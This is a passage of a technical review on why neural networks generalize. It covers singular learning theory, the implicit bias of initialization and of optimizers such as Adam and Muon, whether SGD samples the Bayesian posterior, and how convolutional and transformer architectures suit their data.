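Ordinary linear regression with 1,000 weights also has λ = 500, so to leading order singular learning theory predicts no benefit from the diagonal parametrization or from sparsity. Sparsity first affects the next term of the free energy, lowering it by log log n nats for each zero coefficient, or about 2.6 nats at a million examples. At 100 examples, λ/n is 5 nats for both targets. If the target has length 1, that is ten times the excess loss of always predicting zero (own calculation), so the asymptotic law is not useful at the sample sizes where the two norms differ most.

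The diagonal network supports the guess Murfet made to Filan that the scale of the starting weights enters through the constant term of the free energy. If each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with standard deviation s, then β_i has density K₀(|β_i|/2s²)/(2πs²), where K₀ is a Bessel function with a logarithmic peak at zero and a roughly exponential tail. The sparse target, with ten equal non-zero coefficients, and a dense target with a thousand equal coefficients, both of length 1, have the same λ log n at a million examples, 6,908 nats. The free energy of the sparse target is lower by about 660 nats if s = 1, and by about 2,800 if s = 0.1 (own calculation).

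One can also centre the prior on the starting point u_i = v_i = α. When α is much larger than s, β_i is nearly Gaussian, so the prior favours solutions with a small ℓ2 norm, as gradient descent does (own calculation). The Bayesian account can therefore reproduce the switch between norms, but the switch comes from a term that its main theorem treats as a bounded remainder. A prior also doesn't always correspond to a starting point, because Bayesian learning has no initialization.

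### What else in the initialization matters

The relative sizes of the starting weights also affect which solution training selects. In the kernel regime of Woodworth and colleagues' model, the penalty on β_i² is inversely proportional to the square of that coordinate's starting weight, so coordinates that start larger are penalized less. In the limit of small starting weights, their relative sizes have no effect and training minimizes the ℓ1 norm. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) considers diagonal networks with separate weights in the two layers. In these networks, a strong imbalance between the layers pushes training towards the kernel regime even when the overall scale is small, and balanced starting weights gave the lowest test error on the paper's sparse problem.

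Width has a similar effect. For a product of two matrices with inner width k, Woodworth and colleagues found that the transition happens when the initial output is of order 1/√k. A factorization of width 10,000 can therefore train lazily even when its initial outputs look small, provided they are well above 0.01. The proof requires measurements that commute, but matrix completion experiments showed the same pattern. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, argues more generally that once a wide network's training is stable and every layer contributes, the only free setting is how far the hidden features move. At one extreme the network behaves like a fixed kernel, and at the other it learns features at any width.

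The length of training explains the apparent conflict between these findings and the margin theorems, in which the starting point doesn't matter. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) studies the initialization scale together with the training accuracy. As Vardi explains the result, a diagonal network still gives the ℓ2 solution if training stops at a fixed loss, such as 10⁻¹⁰, and the starting weights are large relative to that accuracy. The network reaches the sparse solution only if training continues for much longer.

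Woodworth and colleagues found in experiments on deep ReLU networks that standard initializations lie near the edge of the kernel regime. If so, neither limiting norm describes ordinary training well.

### Adam, Muon and other optimizers

Changing the optimizer changes the norm used to measure the margin. For a single training example with features (2, 1) and label +1, gradient descent converges to the direction (0.4, 0.2). Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximizes the ℓ1 margin and converges to the direction (0.5, 0). An optimizer that maximizes the ℓ∞ margin, which limits only the largest weight, converges to the direction (⅓, ⅓) (own calculation).

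Adam belongs to this last group, at least in theory. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so all the weights move at similar speeds. Muon, a newer optimizer for large language models, does something similar for matrices. It replaces the gradient matrix with one that has the same singular vectors but has every non-zero singular value set to 1. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) analyses both optimizers for linear classifiers, and later work credits it with showing that idealized Muon maximizes the margin under the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value.

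*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends such results to nonlinear networks. It proves that Adam tends to a KKT point of the ℓ∞ margin problem. Muon does the same for a different norm, the largest spectral norm among the network's weight matrices. The theorem assumes that steps are infinitesimal with a decaying learning rate, and that the weights converge in direction with a positive margin. It also requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU but allows ReLU raised to a power above one.

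The theorem also omits the stability constant, a tiny number added to the denominator of Adam's update to prevent division by zero. As the gradients vanish, this constant eventually dominates the denominator and Adam behaves like gradient descent, which is why an earlier analysis that kept the constant found an ℓ2 margin. Gronich and Vardi argue that omitting it is more realistic because it is negligible throughout ordinary training.

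*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves the corresponding result for Muon in linear classification. Practical Muon divides the gradient by its norm plus a small constant ε and then applies a polynomial a fixed number of times, five by default, instead of computing singular values exactly. For very small gradients this operation is nearly linear, so Muon follows gradient descent and ends at the ordinary ℓ2 margin, which for matrices is the Frobenius margin. If ε is zero and the number of polynomial steps stays fixed, the limit can match neither margin. Letting the number of steps grow logarithmically during training can restore the spectral margin.

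Their theorem describes a stage that practical training is unlikely to reach. Five applications of the standard polynomial multiply very small singular values by about 485, so with the default ε of 10⁻⁷, the update becomes nearly linear only when the gradient norm is well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. For the logistic loss without momentum and inputs of norm 1, the theorem also requires a learning rate of at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ (own calculation). The idealized analysis may be the better guide to ordinary training.

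Batch size also affects the margin. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) found that small batches made the spectral margin collapse when a two-layer network was trained on MNIST with spectral descent, and that stronger momentum gradually restored it. These papers show that the implicit bias doesn't depend on the architecture alone. They don't establish which margin gives lower test error on natural data.

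### Where norms stop explaining the choice

This approach is not exact even for a single ReLU neuron. Vardi reports that when gradient flow starts from zero and fits the training data with squared loss, there is no non-constant function of the weights that the resulting solution always minimizes. Its ℓ2 norm is, however, at most twice that of the smallest-norm solution.

In matrix factorization, the model is a product of two matrices, and the task is to recover an unknown matrix from partial observations. Researchers conjectured in 2017 that gradient flow from small weights minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Later work refuted this, showing that in some matrix completion problems every norm may go to infinity while the rank of the solution stays low. Researchers now describe gradient flow from infinitesimal weights as a process that behaves like an algorithm that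 increases the rank greedily, one step at a time. This is still an implicit bias, but it describes the path that training takes rather than a quantity that the final solution minimizes.

Distance in weight space is also an unreliable guide to which solution gradient flow selects. For the diagonal network, Woodworth and colleagues computed the penalty that corresponds to choosing the perfect fit closest to the starting weights. It agrees with gradient flow's true penalty only in the limits of large and small α. In between, it has a different form and approaches the ℓ1 norm much faster as α shrinks. In diagonal networks with D layers, gradient flow on squared loss from tiny weights gives the ℓ1 solution at every depth, whereas minimizing the length of the weights corresponds to an ℓ_{2/D} penalty on β.

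The margin theorems for classification extend further, but they require the network to be homogeneous. Residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, are generally not homogeneous, and Vardi describes their implicit bias as poorly understood. Standard transformers are not homogeneous either, because scaling the weights inside attention changes which tokens the network attends to, as well as the size of its output. However, Lyu and Li observed a rising margin in convolutional networks with bias terms, which also break homogeneity, so the behaviour may extend beyond the networks the proof covers. Gradient flow also leaves out finite steps and gradient noise, which can favour flat minima.

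Theorists can work out what a maximum-margin network looks like for a few structured tasks, such as modular addition, but not for classifying photographs. They therefore can't yet use the margin theorems to predict that Inception will make fewer mistakes on photographs than a fully connected network of the same size.

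## Gradient noise, flat minima and the Bayesian posterior

The λ/n law describes a learner that averages over the posterior, but a trained network is a single setting of the weights, reached by one run of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Applying the law to trained networks therefore requires assuming that SGD ends up roughly where the posterior mass is concentrated. Murfet told Filan that he doesn't know whether this is true and doesn't expect anyone to settle it soon. A smaller gap is that averaging the predictions of many posterior samples gives a lower log loss than a typical sample does. The quantity closest to ordinary test error is therefore the average error of single samples, which Watanabe's theory treats separately.

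### When SGD would sample the posterior

An SGD step follows the gradient on a small batch, which is the full gradient plus noise. If the noise were Gaussian, equally strong in every direction and the same everywhere, SGD with small steps would approximate Langevin dynamics, whose long-run density is proportional to exp(−L_n(w)/T), where L_n is the training loss and T is a temperature. With a flat prior, the posterior is this density at T = 1/n. In Cullen and colleagues' version, T rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size, and full-batch gradient descent is the limit T = 0. Levine cites a related result by Khan and Rue, who derive SGD and many other optimizers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule.

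Real gradient noise varies in strength by direction. Near a minimum with curvature h_i in direction i, SGD with a small learning rate η and batch size B settles to a weight variance of ηc_i/(2Bh_i), where c_i is the variance of the per-example gradients. The posterior variance is 1/(nh_i). The two variances match, up to a temperature, only if c_i is the same in all directions. But for log loss, at weights that reproduce the true distribution, c_i equals h_i, so SGD's variance is η/(2B) in every direction. If one curvature is 10,000 times another, the posterior is 100 times wider in the flatter direction, while SGD's distribution is equally wide in both (own calculation).

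Larsson shows how gradient descent with noise of equal strength in all directions moves along a set of weights with zero training loss. For the toy loss w₁²w₂², this set is the cross formed by the two axes. If the weights start on the w₁ axis, w₂ fluctuates around zero, which produces an average gradient that pushes w₁ towards zero with a strength proportional to 1/w₁. The weights then stick at the centre of the cross, which has the highest multiplicity. For w₁⁴w₂², they leave the w₁ axis, where λ = ½, and stay on the w₂ axis, where λ = ¼. Noise can therefore move the weights to more degenerate solutions without changing the training loss.

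Reaching the centre may take a long time. Half of all walks that start at a distance of 1 from it on the first cross arrive within about 0.36/η² steps, or 3,600 steps for η = 0.01, if the noise in each weight has standard deviation √2·η per step (own calculation). Larsson derives the limiting motion but doesn't prove that the walk converges to it. The analysis also concerns the loss on a fixed training set, while the λ in the prediction law is that of the expected loss.

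When the noise strength varies with the weights, SGD can settle where the posterior density is low. Ganguli (2023), in *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, considers two neurons with identical biases and identical incoming and outgoing weights. Every example gives them the same gradient, so SGD can never separate them, and near this state the noise that would separate them is weak. In a one-weight model of the effect, suppose the loss near its maximum is −aθ²/2 and the noise has variance s²θ² per unit of time. Then log|θ| drifts at a rate of a − s²/2, so if s² exceeds 2a, the weight collapses onto the maximum, where the posterior density is low (own calculation).

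Ganguli's group found such collapse in some layers of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, where many neurons had become near-copies of each other. In a linear model, the collapsed states had higher training error but lower generalization error. Ganguli suggests that this is one reason keeping the learning rate large after the training loss levels off can help. SGD may thus favor simple networks, as the posterior does, without sampling from it.

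### Transitions in a toy model

The best evidence that SGD and the posterior find the same solutions comes from a very small network. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, trained an autoencoder that compresses six features into two numbers and reconstructs them, with one feature active at a time. Each feature has a direction in the plane. At many critical points, where the gradient of the expected loss is zero, these directions form a regular polygon. The pentagon leaves out one feature, with λ = 7 and a squared error of 0.0687. The hexagon represents all six, with λ = 8.5 and an error of 0.0482.

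With enough data, the posterior should move from the pentagon to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues calculated from the free energy that this transition would occur at about 600 examples, and in samples from the posterior it occurred between 600 and 700. The model's log-likelihood is minus half the squared error, so the loss and λ terms alone would put the transition near 1,000 examples (own calculation). The constant terms therefore matter even in this small model.

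SGD runs on 1,000 examples paused at critical points of the same family, and the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) rose as the loss fell. Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior favours the hexagon at that sample size. They say that transitions in SGD and in the posterior are not necessarily related, since two solutions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier. They hypothesize only that whenever SGD moves between two solutions, the posterior has a transition between the same two at some sample size. Their analysis supports this for most of the moves they observed and is inconclusive for two.

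Murfet makes a similar distinction. If two solutions are close together and differ in how they fit the next feature of the data, he thinks their learning coefficients reasonably predict which one SGD will reach, and experiments can test this prediction. If the solutions are far apart, the outcome depends on the whole path of training. The general link is still a conjecture, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes it as one.

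Much current work doesn't rely on the strong form of the premise. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each training checkpoint as its own local Bayesian model. The LLC then describes the region SGD has reached, whether or not the posterior over the whole weight space concentrates there. This is enough for studying how a network develops, but it doesn't predict test error.

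### What "Almost Bayesian" derives and measures

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, drop the assumption that SGD spreads like ordinary Brownian motion, whose distance from the start grows as √t. Late in training the weights spread more slowly. The theory treats the low-loss region as a porous material, with λ as the dimension of the pores and a "spectral dimension" d_s that measures how much of the material SGD reaches over time. A relation from the physics of porous media then gives

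distance travelled ∝ t^(d_s/2λ).

Within a region where λ is roughly constant, the derived steady state is

p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s),

where the analyst chooses the length scale ξ and the friction constant is set to 1. This is a posterior at an altered temperature, and the temperature depends on how easily SGD can move through the region. The derivation assumes large batches, a suitable learning rate and an approximate steady state, and it doesn't explicitly cover Adam.

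The prediction that d_s is at most λ held for all six language and image models in the main comparison. The estimates were λ = 32 and d_s = 21.4 for a language model with a million parameters, and λ = 72 and d_s = 0.57 for the image network ResNet18. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker obtained d_s by fitting the exponent of the distance curve and multiplying it by 2λ. The inequality therefore only requires the exponent to be at most ½, which would be true of any weights that spread no faster than Brownian motion, whatever their λ. ResNet18's exponent is 0.004, so doubling the training time moves its weights about 0.3% further (own calculation).

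A second experiment tests the link to the posterior more directly. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical small networks to separate two interleaved crescents of points, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share with its share in an approximate posterior sample. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After the temperature correction, the two distributions almost agreed, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.009. However, they chose ξ by how well it made the theory fit the SGD solutions, which partly explains the agreement. The result is encouraging, but a test with ξ fixed in advance would be much more convincing.

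### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones. At a flat minimum, the loss stays low under small changes to the weights, so a small difference between the training and expected loss functions should raise the loss only slightly. Interest grew when Keskar and colleagues reported in 2016 that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse generalization. Researchers usually measure sharpness by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

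The main objection to explaining generalization by flatness is that rescaling a ReLU network changes its Hessian but not its function. For one neuron with incoming weight w, outgoing weight a and loss ½(aw − 1)², the largest Hessian eigenvalue at w = a = 1 is 2. At w = 0.1 and a = 10, the network computes the same function, but the eigenvalue is 100.01 (own calculation). Hessian eigenvalues therefore can't measure generalization unless the scale of the weights is fixed. The LLC is unchanged by smooth changes of coordinates, and it is ½ at both points.

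This invariance is a limitation, because gradient descent responds to sharpness. It can settle at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue is below about 2/η. With η = 0.05 the limit is 40, so gradient descent can settle at the first point but not at the second (own calculation). All the minima of this loss lie on a smooth curve and have the same λ, so the LLC can't explain why training would end at one rather than another. Larsson cites a proof that SGD drifts towards the flatter parts of such smooth sets. A bias towards flat minima is therefore different from a bias towards low λ, and SGD may have both.

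### An error bound for any trained network

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, connect λ to networks trained by any method. They prove that the rank of the Hessian is at most 2λ at a local minimizer of an analytic expected loss. This fits the earlier split of λ into half the number of curved directions plus a non-negative contribution from higher-order terms.

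They use the rank to bound the error. Let w₀ be a global minimizer of the expected loss. Their theorem gives a radius δ such that every w within δ of w₀ satisfies

expected loss(w) ≤ training loss(w) + 96√(2λ(w₀)GM/n) + Cδ² + s,

with probability at least 1 − exp(−ns²/2M²). M is an upper limit on the loss, G measures how fast the loss changes with the weights, and C is a constant. The model must contain the truth. The bound holds for a single trained network, whichever algorithm produced it, so it needs no assumption that SGD imitates the posterior.

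The theorem is of limited use for explaining generalization. With λ = 7 and G = M = 1, the square-root term falls below 0.1 only at about 13 million examples. Much of the result also comes from requiring w to be close to w₀. The gradient of the expected loss is zero at w₀, so every w within δ already has an expected loss within a multiple of δ² of the best possible (own calculation). It is harder to explain why training should end there. The proof first derives a bound using the Hessian rank, then replaces the rank with the larger number 2λ. The version with the rank is at least as tight, so the theorem gives no evidence that higher-order degeneracy improves generalization.

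Muta and Imaizumi's example is a linear network y = UVx with three inputs, two hidden neurons and ten outputs, where the true map has rank 1. They give three global minimizers that compute the same function but have λ = 7, 10.5 and 7. One hidden neuron is enough for this map, so the other contributes nothing. Fitting the map accounts for 6 of each λ. Setting only the spare neuron's incoming weights to zero fixes two more numbers and adds 1, while setting only its outgoing weights to zero fixes nine more and adds 4.5. When both sets of weights are zero, the smaller addition applies, so λ is again 7. The Hessian at this third minimizer has rank 12, half of which is 6, so it does not capture the added 1 (own calculation).

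In the same example, SGD can reach different solutions from those the posterior favours. At 10,000 examples, the posterior favours λ = 7 over λ = 10.5 by 3.5 log n, or about 32 nats. But gradient flow keeps UᵀU − VVᵀ constant. If the outgoing weights U start at zero and V starts with rank 2, V must keep rank 2, so every perfect fit that gradient flow can reach has λ = 10.5 (own calculation). Training then ends in a region with almost no posterior mass, but the network still computes the correct function and its test error is no worse.

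For nonlinear networks, Muta and Imaizumi had to estimate λ. They built small networks that output zero and compared the estimates with the Hessian eigenvalues. With GELU, a smooth activation, 2λ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. With ReLU, which isn't analytic and so falls outside the theorem, the results did not clearly support the bound.

### Training without noise or without gradients

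A network can generalize well without gradient noise, which is evidence against noise being the reason networks generalize. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch. With random data augmentation, it reached 95.68% accuracy on held-out images, comparable to a strong SGD baseline that also used random augmentation. When they removed the randomness from the augmentation too, so that each step used the exact gradient, accuracy was still over 95%.

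Plain full-batch training did not achieve this. Geiping and colleagues needed longer training, aggressive gradient clipping and an explicit penalty on the size of the gradients. The penalty imitates an effect of finite steps. SGD with learning rate η approximately follows the gradient of the loss plus η/4 times the average squared norm of the batch gradients. The experiment therefore shows that randomness is not necessary, but some of the bias that usually comes with it may still matter. The experiment also weakens the Langevin argument as an explanation of generalization, because a run without noise has zero temperature and cannot sample a posterior.

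Other experiments did not use gradients. Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested "guess and check", which draws random weights until a setting fits the training data. This amounts to one draw from a posterior that gives zero probability to any imperfect fit. They reported generalization comparable to gradient descent, but tested only small training sets because the method is slow. According to Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Peleg and Hein later found confounding factors in those experiments, and in their own tests guess and check did worse than gradient descent, most clearly in wide networks.

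Alexander and colleagues then proved that the answer can depend on the network's width and depth. They studied products of matrices that must recover a low-rank matrix from too few measurements. Guess and check gets worse as the width grows, until it is no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. It improves towards perfect recovery with greater depth, at least for linear networks with a normalized Gaussian prior. Gradient descent from small weights generalized well throughout their experiments. In this setting, the premise fails for wide networks, where the posterior generalizes worse than gradient descent.

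In the linear case, width has this effect because each entry of the product is a sum over many hidden neurons, so the entries approach independent Gaussians under the prior. Observing some of them then gives no information about the rest. Width has a similar effect on the learning coefficient λ. In the earlier product of two 10 × 10 matrices, λ was lower for true maps of low rank. If the inner width is 20 or more, λ is 50 for every rank, so to leading order the posterior no longer favours low-rank maps (own calculation). The fall in λ with depth that Lau and colleagues found also agrees with the second theorem, although λ describes large samples and these theorems concern small ones.

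A newer result for ReLU networks is more favourable to random solutions. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly at random, within fixed limits, from those that fit the data. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can represent the true function, the probability of a wrong prediction on new data is at most of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. This is because a great many slightly different weight settings make the large network reproduce the small one, and together they fill a much larger volume than the settings that fit the data but predict badly.

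With w = 5, d = 2, W = 100 and D = 5, the product wdWD is 5,000, while the large network has around 40,000 weights or more, depending on its inputs (own calculation). The bound still grows with W, so it doesn't contradict Alexander and colleagues. The bound also extends to training sets with some corrupted labels, which the random network has to fit too. These theorems make it plausible that much of the inductive bias comes from the architecture, but a random solution is not always as good as the one gradient descent finds.

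### Learning one rank at a time

Deep linear networks are the clearest case in which gradient descent and the posterior follow similar sequences. Take a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, and suppose its small starting weights are balanced between the layers and aligned with the singular vectors of the true map. The network's strength s along a singular vector with true singular value σ then obeys

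ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

Each s stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. If every s starts at one millionth, the directions with σ = 5, 1 and 0.2 are half learned at times 1.5, 6.9 and 30.5 (own calculation). Between these times, the network is close to the best rank-1 map, then the best rank-2 map. With large starting weights, a nearly constant factor replaces 2s, so all directions are learned at the same rate and the stages disappear.

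As the sample grows, a Bayesian learner can add directions in the same order as gradient descent. With unit noise, learning a direction lowers the expected loss by σ²/2 per example, and the learner adds it once nσ²/2 exceeds the increase in λ times log n. The sample size at each transition therefore scales roughly as 1/σ², whereas the training time for gradient descent scales as 1/σ (own calculation). The Bayesian sequence also depends on λ rising with rank, which stops being true in a wide enough factorization, while gradient descent from small weights still learns in stages.

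Murfet told Filan that the Bayesian account of increasing complexity exactly describes training in deep linear networks, though he added that even there the theory of the training dynamics is incomplete. Chen and colleagues cite one nonlinear case, in which Abbe and colleagues (2023) proved that SGD learns a function of a few projections of the input in steps of increasing complexity, but the proof restricts both the model and the inputs. For general nonlinear networks, the claim that SGD moves through solutions in order of increasing λ is still a conjecture.

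## Explanations from the architecture's fit to the data

A wide enough fully connected network can compute anything that a convolutional network can, so Inception's lead over the fully connected network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment can't come from the functions it can express. Architecture-based theories attribute such a lead to how well the architecture suits the data. In simple cases, theorists can work out how many training examples each architecture needs.

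### Four properties and the data they suit

Locality means each neuron in a layer receives input from only a small patch, such as 3 × 3 pixels. It suits data in which neighbouring values are informative together, like the pixels along an edge. Weight sharing means the layer applies the same filter to every patch, which suits data in which a pattern has the same meaning wherever it appears. A fully connected layer that turns a 32 × 32 grey image into another of the same size has 1,048,576 weights. Locality with 3 × 3 patches reduces this to 9,216, and adding weight sharing reduces it to 9 (own calculation, ignoring biases and letting patches wrap around the edges).

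A function is equivariant to a transformation if transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way. For example, shifting an image shifts the output of a convolutional layer by the same amount. Averaging that output over all positions makes the result invariant, meaning the shift doesn't change it. This suits labels that don't depend on position, such as whether an image contains a cat.

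In a hierarchical architecture, each layer combines features from the layer below into larger ones. This suits data whose parts are made of smaller parts. For example, an image of a face contains eyes and a mouth, which are made of edges.

A network can have one of these properties without another. A locally connected network, for example, uses small patches but learns separate weights for each. Comparing it with a convolutional network isolates the effect of weight sharing.

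### Why full connection needs more examples

Training methods can be equivariant too, and this puts fully connected networks at a disadvantage. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, consider multiplying every training and test input, as a vector of pixel values, by the same orthogonal matrix. This rotates the vectors in the space of pixel values, which scrambles the picture rather than turning it.

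A first-layer neuron depends on x only through w·x, which stays the same when the inputs and the weights w rotate together. Gaussian starting weights have the same distribution after a rotation. Each gradient step adds a combination of training inputs to w, and this combination rotates with the inputs. The trained network therefore makes the same predictions on the rotated data as on the original, apart from the randomness of the starting weights. This holds at any width and depth, and also with momentum or an ℓ2 penalty. Simon and colleagues used the same symmetry to show that fully connected kernels learn parity slowly, but here the network's features can change during training.

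A rotation-equivariant method that learns a task from n examples must also learn every rotated version of it from n examples. In Li and colleagues' task, each input has 2d Gaussian coordinates, and the label is positive if the first d have a larger sum of squares than the last d. The rotated versions include every rule of the form "is aᵀUb positive?", where a and b are the two halves of the input and U is any d × d orthogonal matrix. U has d(d−1)/2 degrees of freedom, so the number of clearly different rules grows exponentially with d². Each label gives at most one bit, so finding the right rule takes on the order of d² examples. A two-layer convolutional network that squares its inputs and pools each half has only a few weights to learn, so the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on d.

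A regression version, in which the target is Σ α_i x_i² with unknown coefficients α_i, gives explicit constants. To reduce the squared error to a fraction ε of the target's power, a rotation-equivariant method needs at least d(d+3)(1−ε)/2 − 1 examples, while a convolutional network needs at most d. For 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and ε = 0.1, these bounds are about 4.25 million and 3,072 examples (own calculation).

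The convolutional network's advantage here comes from treating the original coordinates as special and has little to do with local patterns. Adam also treats them as special, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the d² result doesn't apply to Adam. A fully connected network trained with Adam is still equivariant to permutations, so shuffling the pixels of all images in the same way doesn't change its predictions. Li and colleagues use this property in a second task, where each image is a row of d pixels, two of them white. The network must tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them.

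Suppose the test image has white pixels at positions 5 and 6, and no training image has a white pixel at position 6 or 7. Swapping pixels 6 and 7 leaves the training images unchanged but changes the test image's class. A permutation-equivariant method must treat the original and swapped test images alike, so it can't classify both correctly except by chance. It needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its average error to 25%. A convolutional network can learn the task perfectly once it has seen both classes, and nine examples will include both with more than 99% probability (own calculation).

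Because of this symmetry, the fully connected network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment should still average about 52% test accuracy if we shuffled the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image in the same way. Inception should lose much of its advantage, because its small filters would cover unrelated pixels.

Li and colleagues compared the two architectures on CIFAR-10 photographs, labelling each image by whether its first colour channel had a larger norm than its second. Convolutional networks with 10 hidden channels consistently generalized better than fully connected ones with thousands of hidden units per layer. This artificial label suits convolution, so the experiment doesn't show that labels like "cat" and "truck" have the structure in the theorem.

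### Small filters matter more than shared weights

Both of Li and colleagues' separations compare fully connected networks with convolutional ones, which combine locality and weight sharing. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021) separated these two properties in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*. They studied kernel regression with the kernels of one-hidden-layer networks that are either convolutional with average pooling or locally connected. The target is a sum of random functions, each depending on a patch of t neighbouring inputs, and the learner's filters have size s.

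If s is at least t, the error falls as n^(−β) with

β = α/s,

where a larger α means a smoother target. The exponent depends on the learner's filter size but not on the total number of inputs d. It is the same with and without weight sharing.

To see why, take s = t and write the target as a sum of waves. The number of waves with frequency below k on an s-dimensional patch grows as k^s. A kernel learns roughly as many eigenfunctions as it has examples, so n examples cover frequencies up to about n^(1/s). The target's power above frequency k falls as k^(−α), which leaves an error of about n^(−α/s). If the target's patches are smaller than the learner's filters, the target has power in fewer waves, but the kernel isn't built to favor those waves, so the exponent stays the same.

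For α = 1, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples with filters of size 3 and 512 times as many with filters of size 9 (own calculation). If the filters are smaller than the target's patches, the learner can't represent the target and its error levels off above zero.

Weight sharing divides the number of examples needed by the number of patches, because a locally connected learner without it has to learn the same function separately at each position. Favero and colleagues conclude that locality is the main source of the convolutional advantage. This is right about the exponent of the learning curve, but weight sharing can still improve the constant factor by a large amount. A 32 × 32 image with a patch at every position has 1,024 patches, so sharing could reduce the number of examples needed about a thousandfold (own calculation).

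The derivation relies on the non-rigorous kernel error formula and on uniformly distributed inputs. A related result with a penalty term replaces that formula with a proven theorem, but it still assumes uniform inputs and that the kernel's eigenfunctions can be treated as Gaussian. In simulations with up to a few thousand examples, the measured exponents agreed well with the predictions, even for inputs on a sphere. On CIFAR-10, error also fell faster for kernels with smaller filters. The main limitation is that the target adds up contributions from separate patches, so it can't express a rule in which the meaning of one patch depends on another patch far away.

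### Hierarchical data need depth and feature learning

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks with such long-range dependence. Its Random Hierarchy Model generates data like a small grammar. A class label produces a group of s high-level features, using one of m equally likely rules. Each of these features produces s lower-level features in the same way. After L levels, the result is a string of d = s^L symbols. Groups that come from the same feature are synonyms, because exchanging them doesn't change the label. The rules are random, except that no group can come from two different features.

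Deep networks learned these tasks from about

n = n_c · m^L

examples, where n_c is the number of classes. Since m^L equals d raised to the power log m/log s, this number is polynomial in the input dimension. With s = 2, L = 3, eight classes, eight symbols per level and m = 8, it comes to 4,096 examples out of 16.8 million possible strings (own calculation). Networks with a single hidden layer needed a number proportional to the total number of strings, which grows exponentially with d.

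The formula comes from comparing a signal with sampling noise. The random rules make some groups of symbols more common in one class than in another, and synonyms share the same class frequencies. The signal is the typical relative difference in these frequencies between classes, which is (m^L/mv)^(−1/2) with v symbols per level. A training set of n examples contains about n/(n_c·m·v) cases of each group at each position in each class, so the noise is a relative error of (n/(n_c·m·v))^(−1/2). The two are equal when n = n_c · m^L. In the example above, each group then appears at a given position about eight times per class, and the signal and noise are both about 35% (own calculation).

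Once the signal exceeds the noise, a network can identify synonyms by their association with the labels and replace each group of synonyms with a single feature. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this by swapping synonyms in the input. The internal representations of trained networks stopped responding to the swaps at the same sample size where test error fell.

When the correlations between groups and labels were removed but the hierarchy was kept, convolutional networks whose layout matched the hierarchy stayed close to chance, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. Matched networks in the lazy regime also failed on the original task, which had those correlations. A network whose architecture fits the data therefore generalizes only if the labels provide a detectable signal about the intermediate features and the network can learn those features.

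Deep fully connected networks also succeeded with a number of examples polynomial in d. In a simplified analysis of one gradient step, weight sharing doesn't reduce the number of examples needed, because averaging over positions weakens the signal and the noise equally. The Random Hierarchy Model is therefore good evidence for the value of depth, but it doesn't explain why Inception beats a fully connected network.

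### Transformers and sensitive functions

Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, use attention rather than small filters and fixed neighbourhoods. In each layer, attention lets every position take a weighted average of information from all the others. This favours functions whose output rarely changes when a single input token changes.

The sensitivity of a function of n bits at a given string is the number of single-bit flips that would change the output. Average sensitivity is the mean over all n-bit strings. The table gives values for 25 bits (own calculation). PARITY returns whether the number of ones is even, MAJORITY returns whether ones outnumber zeros, and FIRST returns the first bit.

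| Function | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity zero |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 25 | 0% |
| MAJORITY | 4.0 | 69% |
| FIRST | 1 | 0% |

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older recurrent design that reads its input one token at a time. When both had almost fitted the same Boolean training data, the transformers had learned functions with lower sensitivity. Transformers also had lower sensitivity than LSTMs when their weights were random, so the bias exists before training.

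*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces this preference to the architecture. Attention spreads its weight over n positions, so changing one token typically changes the average by an amount of order 1/n. Layer normalization can amplify the change because it divides a position's activations by their standard deviation, which may be very small. A transformer can therefore compute PARITY, but only with large weights or very strong amplification. Strong amplification is fragile because a slight change in the weights increases the standard deviation.

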